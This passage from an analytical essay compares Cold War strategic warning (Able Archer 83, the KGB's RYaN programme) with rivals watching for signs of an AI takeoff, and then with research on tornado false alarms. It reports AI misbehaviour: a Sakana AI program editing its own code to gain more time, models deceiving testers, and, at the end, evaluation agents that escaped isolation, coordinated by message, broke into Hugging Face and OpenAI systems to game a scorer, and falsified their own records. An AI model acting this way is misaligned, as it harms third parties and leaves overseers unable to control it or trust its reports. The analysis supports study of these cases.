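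Andropov may have been more frightened than his generals. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed that an attack could come at any moment. Andropov's own remarks don't consistently support this. He had told Mielke in 1981 that the Americans were not willing to start a war, and in January 1983 he told a West German politician he was worried that a drunken American sergeant might press the button. That was a fear of accidental war, which RYaN's indicators of a planned attack would not have helped him foresee.

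Yesin's recollection probably best reflects the mood in the armed forces. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise, but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike.

### Whether RYaN made the fear worse

The Advisory Board called RYaN a major factor in Soviet perceptions of Able Archer 83. Miles replies that none of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects RYaN with the exercise, and that the link depends on Gordievsky's testimony.

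The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the claim. The fighter-bombers were on alert by the evening of 2 November. The KGB sent its residencies a list of signs of an attack on 5 November, according to Colom Piella, and Gordievsky dated the urgent telegram about an alert at American bases to 8 or 9 November. Neither message can have caused an alert that had started days earlier. Even if the telegram existed, Kramer suggests that Moscow may only have been asking officers to report any rumour, as RYaN required. Colom Piella thinks the extra security at American bases was probably a response to the bombing in Beirut. If so, the KGB mistook precautions against terrorists for preparations for nuclear war, which is the kind of false alarm to expect from a list of signs that can have innocent causes.

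The alert also came through a different chain of command. Kutakhov ordered it, and the Soviet armed forces had their own intelligence service and a long history of listening to NATO's practice nuclear messages. Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert, so the signals evidence for it does not depend on him, which makes that evidence more valuable. But the best evidence of Soviet military action and the best evidence about RYaN therefore come from separate sources, and no known document connects them. The armed forces could have gone on the same alert if RYaN had never existed.

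RYaN could still have done harm more gradually. Colom Piella has shown that there was no finished warning system in November 1983, but KGB officers were already sending reports every two weeks, and these could alarm readers without a computer. By Perroots's account, Gordievsky told his debriefers that the London residency had sent some reports in the summer of 1983 that might have "hyped the war hysteria". Danilevich thought the KGB may have overstated the tension because its officers exaggerated military matters they did not understand.

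RYaN may therefore have added to Soviet leaders' fear, as Gordievsky's account of the reporting loop suggests. But the Pershing missiles, Reagan's speeches and the navy flights would have worried them anyway, and historians cannot tell how much RYaN added without the reports that reached Andropov in 1983.

### How close anyone came to acting

The documented preparations were serious. If the American reports are right, Soviet units moved nuclear weapons towards the aircraft that would carry them, and pilots were ready to take off at half an hour's notice. But preparations for a first strike and for retaliation may look the same from outside, which is probably why the Advisory Board mentioned both possibilities. The National Security Archive, which takes the scare very seriously, has found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Yesin said that his missile forces "didn't have to get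 close to the launch", and he thought the tension was lower than during the 1962 crisis, when he had served in Cuba.

There is no sign that any Soviet leader considered ordering an attack that week. The remaining danger was that something else might have gone wrong while the aircraft were armed. Soviet planners believed that the side that struck first would have a large and perhaps decisive advantage. In their exercise that year, Zapad 83, they had rehearsed a pre-emptive strike in response to reliable information that NATO had decided to attack. In Ellsberg's terms, that expected advantage lowered how probable a NATO attack had to seem before striking first looked worthwhile. Soviet leaders do not seem to have reached that threshold in November, but a real Western alert could have moved them towards it.

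### Perroots's advice

On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read the report about the fighter-bombers in East Germany and discussed it with his analysts. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was some unusual activity, probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should prepare more of their own forces for combat. Perroots advised him to watch carefully and wait, because there was "insufficient evidence" to justify raising the real alert. Minter did not raise it, and within several days the Soviet air units returned to normal.

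Perroots was missing much of the evidence when he gave this advice.

| Soviet action | When it began | When American intelligence reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter-bombers in East Germany go on alert | By the evening of 2 November | 4 November |
| Routine military flying stops | By 4 November | About 9 November |
| Air army in Poland prepares to use nuclear weapons | About the same time as the alert in East Germany | 2 December |

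The halt in flying was easy to miss because each quiet day had an innocent explanation. The alert began on a Wednesday night, no aircraft flew on Thursday or Friday, and the weekend and the holiday for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution followed. Perroots later proposed moving the exercise away from the holiday because he thought the overlap created a warning problem that analysts could never solve.

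Perroots remembered no special tension in Europe that autumn, and he did not know what the KGB had been telling its officers to look for. Gordievsky's full account did not reach him until 1985. In light of what he had learned since, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." According to the CIA officials who replied to him, he believed his judgement had been correct, but "for the wrong reasons". The Advisory Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

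His ignorance may have helped, because an officer who knew that Soviet units were preparing nuclear weapons, but not that they feared an attack, would have had strong grounds for arming his own aircraft. NATO was then simulating State Orange, one of its higher alert stages, and American bases were pretending to prepare combat aircraft. According to Perroots, Gordievsky had reported that analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from State Orange. If Minter had started real preparations during the simulated ones, Soviet observers would have seen something close to what those analysts had predicted. According to the CIA officials' summary of his concerns, Perroots feared that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert that could have "serious escalatory consequences".

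Perroots would have been better placed if he had known about both the nuclear preparations and the fear behind them, since the fear was a reason not to respond in kind. The facts he was missing happened to be the ones most likely to provoke him, but not knowing them would have left NATO's aircraft exposed on the ground if the Soviets had really been preparing to attack. The episode therefore doesn't show that the West is safer when its intelligence is poor.

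Popular accounts often credit Perroots with ending the crisis, and Jones and colleagues think he may have done so. That is hard to establish, because the Soviet alert might have ended with the exercise whatever he advised. He did avoid adding a real Western alert to the one simulated in the exercise. A tripwire that required NATO to match any Soviet alert would have left him no choice. The report he read on 5 November was accurate, so the tripwire would have worked as designed, and American crews would have begun arming their aircraft.

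## When rivals watch each other for signs of takeoff

Perroots was at least watching aircraft, which analysts can photograph and count. A takeoff in a rival's AI programme would happen on chips inside buildings that look like any other data centre. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting". They also think that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about which was ahead.

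A developer can rerun a doubtful test on its own model, but a government cannot do this with a rival's secret model, and the rival may be trying to deceive it. States have reason to hide their progress if they fear sabotage, and companies that want government money have reason to exaggerate theirs. The responses to a warning sign are also more dangerous between rivals. A developer can improve its safeguards after a worrying result, but a government that thinks its rival is pulling ahead may race to catch up or sabotage the rival's work.

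A race can do harm even if nobody attacks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The report also argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI.

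### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to discourage such a race in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that had it alone could dominate every other state, so rivals would sabotage a state's project before it succeeded. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

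The proposed arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Under the proposal, rivals would also discuss their limits, let each other verify what they are doing, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

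The comparison with nuclear weapons hides a difference in the warning each kind of deterrence needs. A state with missiles on submarines can wait until after an attack to retaliate. MAIM requires a state to act before the superintelligence exists, so it depends on strategic warning.

The most important thing to detect is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and his co-authors' term for AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. A government would have to learn that a rival was attempting one, find the machines and judge how much time was left. It would also have to distinguish those machines from ones that run chatbots for the public. That may be the hardest part, because the same chips can do both kinds of work, and a company could switch between them with no change visible from outside.

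### The signs and their innocent causes

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see each other's work well enough for this to succeed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he objects that the proposal relies too heavily on tracking computing power, chips and data centres. He would also track energy, talent, and advances in algorithms, model design and learning from less data. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests monitoring electricity grids and chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

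Each of the main signs has innocent causes, and a real takeoff might not produce it.

| Sign | Innocent cause | How a takeoff could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Demand for chatbots and cloud computing is growing | The work takes place at existing sites |
| Chip purchases | A country is building a national cloud service or expects export controls | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
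| Higher power use | New factories or a heatwave raise demand | The site has its own generators |
| Researchers hired, or gone quiet | A company is expanding, or no longer lets staff publish | AI agents do the work of new staff |
| Secrecy | Companies guard their methods against theft | The company keeps publishing less important work |

The physical signs can reveal that a large site exists but show little about what happens there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite photographs are useful for spotting construction but unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images may show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, which suggests that its chips are running constantly, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

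Counting chips gives a rough limit on how much computing power a state could hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Hiding a site with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would be difficult, though watchers could not rule it out with full confidence. Chip counts therefore offer some reassurance about giant secret data centres, but not about a takeoff at a known site, which would require no hidden chips.

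AI research also needs relatively few chips, and its other inputs leave little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore predicts that covert AI research will be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes. The best evidence may have to come from people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre depends on many of them, including researchers, equipment sellers and cooling technicians. A researcher could explain what the chips were for, which satellite images can't show.

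Arnold thinks China probably has the easier job of watching its rival, because Western laboratories have lax security and leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state that closely monitors its own citizens. China may also have more signs of takeoff to find. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. The first strong signs of takeoff could well appear in the United States and be seen by Chinese analysts, although American discussions often cast Washington as the watcher. Anthropic's November declaration about automated research has already made one such sign public.

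### How both kinds of error weaken the threat

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and sabotages its data centres, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. China might retaliate. It would also have less reason to avoid a bid for superintelligence in future, because avoiding one had not protected it from attack.

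Suppose, for illustration, that rivals sabotage 80% of secret bids for superintelligence and, by mistake, 10% of harmless programmes. A state that gives up its bid then lowers its risk of sabotage by 70 percentage points. If rivals see less clearly, and sabotage only 50% of bids but 40% of harmless programmes, giving up the bid lowers the risk by only 10 points. Missed bids make bidding less risky and false alarms make holding back more risky, so both reduce what the state gains by holding back.

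Arnold's example of a missed alarm is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their best models, partly through better algorithms, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its chips alone would have underestimated it. The episode is good evidence that outsiders misjudge efficiency, but it is weaker evidence that a state could hide a takeoff, because R1 was not superintelligence and DeepSeek published the model itself.

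Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so considers attacking first. Even a state with no secret project could get caught in this spiral, because it could fear that its rival believed it had one.

### What the proposal's defenders reply

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) agrees that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argues that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without the paper's proposal. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI developers, and military cyber units already prepare attacks on rivals' technology. The proposal would at least add agreed steps, talks and inspections. The danger would indeed exist anyway, but a government that has announced it will sabotage certain projects has to look for them, and it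 may worry that letting a doubtful case pass will make its threat less credible. Officials who must keep looking for something may report it on thin evidence, as RYaN's reporting duties suggest.

They also think the main targets are easy to see. Leading AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that a developer could not easily move them underground. This addresses concerns about secret sites better than concerns about what happens inside known ones.

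The two sides disagree most sharply about how fast a takeoff would be. Arnold mentions the possibility of one within "minutes, hours, or days", while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to intervene. In case it is faster, they propose that states agree on earlier limits with wider safety margins. Earlier limits would give more time, but more harmless projects would cross them. Developers face the same trade-off with the buffers below their own thresholds.

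Other critics complain that the proposal has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that vague limits can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a recursion would be hidden inside a data centre, while everyone would notice a national blackout, so rivals could be unsure both where the limit on recursion lay and whether anyone had crossed it.

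Two of their arguments are in tension. They hold that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot tell who did it, and also that a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor way to communicate this, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure or blame the wrong country.

They also say that a rival that responds by hardening its projects, while refusing talks and inspections, would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a harmless laboratory that had just been sabotaged would probably harden itself too, and its government might not want to reward the attackers with an inspection. Hardening is therefore very weak evidence of belligerence unless it is much more common among states bidding for dominance.

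Deterrence also becomes harder if AI projects harden themselves against sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that projects might use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses until cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike. Under the rule that weighs the harm of needless action against the loss it might prevent, a government should want far stronger evidence before launching missiles than before disrupting a training run, and hardening would not provide that evidence.

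Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubted that the threat would deter a determined state at all, since the state would lose its programme whether it stopped or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. That aim is more modest and more believable than preventing superintelligence.

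### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to rehearse how American officials might react to news of this kind. Participants play the senior members of the National Security Council, who receive news of a crisis, discuss options from their staff, and recommend a course of action to the president. Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 two-hour runs in about a year, covering nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials as well as analysts and specialists.

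The exercise closest to a warning problem is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second round they learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and wanted direct government support.

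Participants could not test either claim. They discussed whether a twelve-month schedule was technically plausible and whether the company had built what it said it had. They wanted the government to be able to answer such questions quickly. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies. They also saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

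The participants disagreed about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to obstruct the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The CIA analysts of 1969 had disagreed just as widely, but unlike these participants, they wrote down their probabilities.

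Researchers disagree about the value of reaching AGI first. James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, because the defender would have too many ways to hide and deliver them. An official who agreed with him would have much less reason for sabotage. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more for stability than what it can really do. In Two Moonshots, the players' beliefs about an untested technology shaped how far they were willing to go, which supports Mueller's argument.

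The exercises are much less informative about false alarms. In every run a crisis had already arrived, so nobody had to find an important report among months of routine ones or decide that nothing was happening. The exercises therefore cannot show how often officials would raise a false alarm in a quiet month. The participants also all played Americans, so no Chinese team could notice their decisions and react. Girven describes the aim as preparedness and not prediction, and the exercises seem well suited to identifying information that officials would need but cannot yet get.

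In the four runs of Robot Insurgency that RAND reported, participants faced an attack of unknown origin and only later learned that AI agents were behind it. If two states were already trying to deter each other by threatening to sabotage data centres, each would be the other's obvious suspect in the hours before the attacker was identified.

### When each side's alarm feeds the other's

Suppose two countries each have a fixed worry of 1, which comes from the other's size, technology and past behaviour. Each also reacts to the other's alarm, because an alarmed country behaves in alarming ways. If *A* and *B* are their levels of alarm and each reacts with a factor of 0.8, then

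*A* = 1 + 0.8*B*

*B* = 1 + 0.8*A*

The two countries are alike, so *A* equals *B* and both equations become *A* = 1 + 0.8*A*. That gives 0.2*A* = 1, so both alarm levels settle at 5. A fifth of each country's alarm comes from its fixed worry, and the rest is a reaction to the other country's alarm.

The next table starts both countries with an alarm of 1 and lets them react to each other once per round.

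| Factor | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | None |

The arithmetic resembles that of the KGB's reporting loop, except that every report can be true. If one country becomes alarmed and moves its AI researchers to a guarded site, the other country's spies will be right to report it. KGB headquarters could have weakened its loop by checking for invented or repeated facts, but such checks would not help two countries that were correctly observing each other's alarm.

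One side's mistake raises alarm on both sides. Suppose *A* misreads a harmless chip purchase and its fixed worry rises from 1 to 2. With a factor of 0.8, *A*'s alarm rises from 5 to 7.8 and *B*'s from 5 to 7.2, although *B* has misread nothing. If either side would resort to sabotage at 7, this one mistake is enough to trigger it. With a factor of 0.5, the same mistake raises *A*'s alarm from 2 to 3.3 and *B*'s from 2 to 2.7.

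One country can also calm both by reacting less. If *A* halves its reaction from 0.8 to 0.4 and *B* changes nothing, *A*'s alarm falls from 5 to 2.1 and *B*'s from 5 to 2.6. The model leaves out the danger that *B* might use the calm to get ahead while *A* is paying less attention. It also treats all alarm above the fixed worry as an echo, so it can't show what a country would lose by reacting too weakly to a real takeoff.

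Nobody has measured this factor for the United States and China. It is probably higher when each side cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, since states then tend to assume the worst. For that reason, Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that fast, visible progress might be safer than slow, secret progress. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous in itself because it leads developers to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on progress being visible, and she assumes it will be moderately so. Fast, secret progress would preserve the ambiguity and leave less time to resolve it.

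Rivals could also sabotage each other without any misunderstanding. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. This result is only as convincing as the payoffs Root assigned. When Root added growing shared risks, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals, conditions for cooperation could appear.

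### What recurs from 1983

Soviet planners feared the Pershing II's short flight time, so even weak early signs of an attack seemed more valuable to them. A fast takeoff would put governments under the same pressure. Even several months might not be enough if a government had to find the AI project, confirm what it was doing and try negotiating before taking other steps.

Defensive readiness can again look like preparation for an attack. In 1983 an armed aircraft could have been waiting to strike first or to retaliate. Security that protects a laboratory's models from thieves also protects them from saboteurs, so a rival might mistake ordinary security for the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja consider a sign of hostile intent. When a safety tripwire in one country calls for stronger security, as Anthropic's does for automated research, the added security could match a warning sign on another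 country's list. Anthropic's November pause in releases is also ambiguous from abroad, since a company that had secretly begun a takeoff might stop releasing models too.

Exercises could also cause false alarms. CNAS recommends that the United States hold one to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Planning for this is sensible. But if Chinese intelligence heard about the exercise, its analysts would have to decide whether it was only an exercise, as Soviet officers did with Able Archer 83.

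Other features of 1983 are missing from the AI case. NATO was not preparing an attack, so any sign that it was would have been false. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to automate AI research, and some alarm about that is justified. A government that wanted to reassure its rival could not truthfully say that nothing was going on.

Much more of the evidence is now public, however. Chinese researchers can read what American companies publish, and leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models for anyone to download, whereas KGB officers had to guess at NATO's intentions from signs such as parked cars. The first response to an alarm need not involve nuclear weapons either, although a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would bring back much of the danger of nuclear war. The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their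 representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Unlike Able Archer 83, takeoff may have no end date. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI could be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. If so, a government that had gone on alert might never get a clear signal that it could stand down.

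## What false alarms do to the next warning

A government that never gets a clear signal to stand down may also never learn whether it was right to go on alert. Weather forecasters rarely have this problem. A tornado warning was false if no tornado touched down in the warned area before the warning expired, and taking shelter does not affect whether one touches down. People who act on a warning about AI can change what happens next, so if no disaster follows, it is much harder to tell whether the warning was false.

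### When an AI alarm counts as false

Suppose a company warns that its new model could help criminals write convincing scam messages, holds it back for six months, and sees no rise in fraud. The company may have predicted wrongly, because the model was never good enough to help. It may have taken a precaution without predicting harm, because it could not rule the danger out. Or perhaps criminals would have used the model if it had been released sooner, and the delay gave banks time to prepare.

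Only a wrong prediction is clearly a false alarm. A precaution is a mistake if the evidence available at the time showed the danger was too unlikely to justify acting. An averted danger is a success, but to outsiders it looks the same as a false alarm.

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first the company published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

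OpenAI had called the decision to delay GPT-2's full release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. That made it closer to a precaution than a prediction, though many people remember it as a company crying wolf. The delay may have averted some harm by giving researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. It probably explains little of why no disaster occurred, since none followed once anyone could download the full model in November. GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous. The worry about the technology was better founded, because people did use later, stronger models for spam and impersonation.

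Anthropic took a more clear-cut precaution in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy then required these safeguards for models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (*Activating ASL-3 protections*). They included filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's very large weights. Anthropic had begun preparing before it needed to, since its previous model had not required these protections, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It expected them to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and occasionally block harmless questions.

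A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Only the claim that a model has reached the threshold can turn out to be false.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but later evidence was inconclusive. When the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had produced ambiguous results. The policy of July 2026 still requires protections of this kind. The absence of an attack would not settle whether the model had crossed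 the threshold, because the model may have been unable to help, nobody may have tried, or the filters may have worked. Nobody can yet say whether the alarm of May 2025 was false, but it was a reasonable precaution because the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the harm they might prevent.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are useful for measuring whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because about three in four are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. This is a large effect, but they inferred it from casualties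 and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by about 18%. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and they urged caution about the result.

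The explanation is also unclear. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. The actual ratio predicted what people did, but their impression of it did not. People may have absorbed the ratio without being able to report it, or these counties may have differed in some other way. Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that did not happen, while 35% described a warning given without good reason.

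A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and the actual share of false warnings in their county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. On average, participants estimated that 39% of warnings in their county were false, when the actual figure was about 88%. Because the share was already so high in most of these counties, the surveys were poorly suited to showing what happens when a fairly reliable warning system gets worse.

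Places differ in more than their false alarms, so an experiment is a useful check. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly assigned people in Britain to forecasts of different quality. In each of ten rounds, participants received 500 points and a forecast, then stated how much they would pay for protection against an extreme season. In the first nine rounds, about 28% of warnings were false in the accurate group and 57% in the group prone to false alarms. After a warning, the group prone to false alarms offered less for protection than the accurate group did. A third group, which experienced many missed alarms, offered more with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast.

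People also fail to act on warnings for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. They had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Neither of the mobile-home parks where residents died had a storm shelter. Someone who counted only how many people took shelter would have mistaken a lack of options for a lack of concern. A government that does nothing after a warning about AI may likewise have no suitable measure ready.

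False alarms probably weaken people's responses to later warnings somewhat, but researchers disagree about how much, and individuals vary. In Carnation, an American town whose emergency siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, while another had driven to the evacuation site every time. Warnings about AI could lose credibility faster than a siren because they come from many companies and critics, and the public may blame all of them for one source's mistake.

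### Alarms about systems that are still weak

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, and they worry more about premature alarms than mistaken ones. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a pattern named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern while the technology is weak, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves enough to make the concern serious, it is hard to raise again because people have learned to dismiss it. One of their examples is a program from Sakana AI that tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task.

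The rule for acting on a probability helps explain how this could happen. When a weak model tries to deceive a tester, ignoring it is reasonable even if the deception is certainly real, because the model can do so little damage. A much stronger model that behaves the same way could do far more. People will misjudge the stronger model if they remember that the behaviour was harmless last time but forget that it was harmless because the model was weak. The tornado studies support this argument only indirectly, because they deal with warnings of tornadoes that never came, whereas the early deceptions really happened.

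Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of inaction but no evidence that habituation caused it. Such evidence would need to show that people who had seen earlier incidents responded less to a new one than people who had not. Their claim that *all* alarms about AI come too early and are correctly dismissed is also too strong. Anthropic's alarm of May 2025 may have been early, but the company responded with safeguards.

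*Will there be warning shots?* adds that a clear warning may never come. The damage an AI does is not proportional to how close it is to superintelligence, so models may do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. Even a frightening event might produce the wrong response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove.

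A related argument is that developers should honour the commitments they would have made a few years ago. If they had written if-then commitments in 2020, the argument goes, they would have promised to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this view, developers should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are in place.

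This *retroactive commitment* is a useful check on developers who move a line slightly further away each time a model reaches it. But anyone who writes the 2020 promise today knows which lines models have crossed and can choose those. Lists that people actually wrote in 2020 would be better evidence. Researchers have also learned since 2020 that even fairly weak models can deceive people, which is a good reason to treat deception as less of an emergency than it once seemed. A pause that lasts until researchers agree might never end, so it needs much stronger evidence than a small precaution does.

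### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a good test of both arguments because the behaviour was neither feeble nor confined to a laboratory. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. On 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and some tasks were impossible. Stuck agents found they could leave one another messages on a shared service for installing software. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

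The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the signs began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note during training asking other agents for a file | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the shared service | A team noticed the messages and internet access, but leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant they were |
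| 4–8 July | Crashed the service, then built a new message board after the repair | Repaired the service, which erased the old messages, and resumed the evaluations |
| 10–12 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, exploited unknown flaws and spread across its servers | No known response |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Received a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the runs |

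Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security data, flagged it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how the flags were obtained. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not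 implemented the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some agents joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task, while others refused. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read so much material. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

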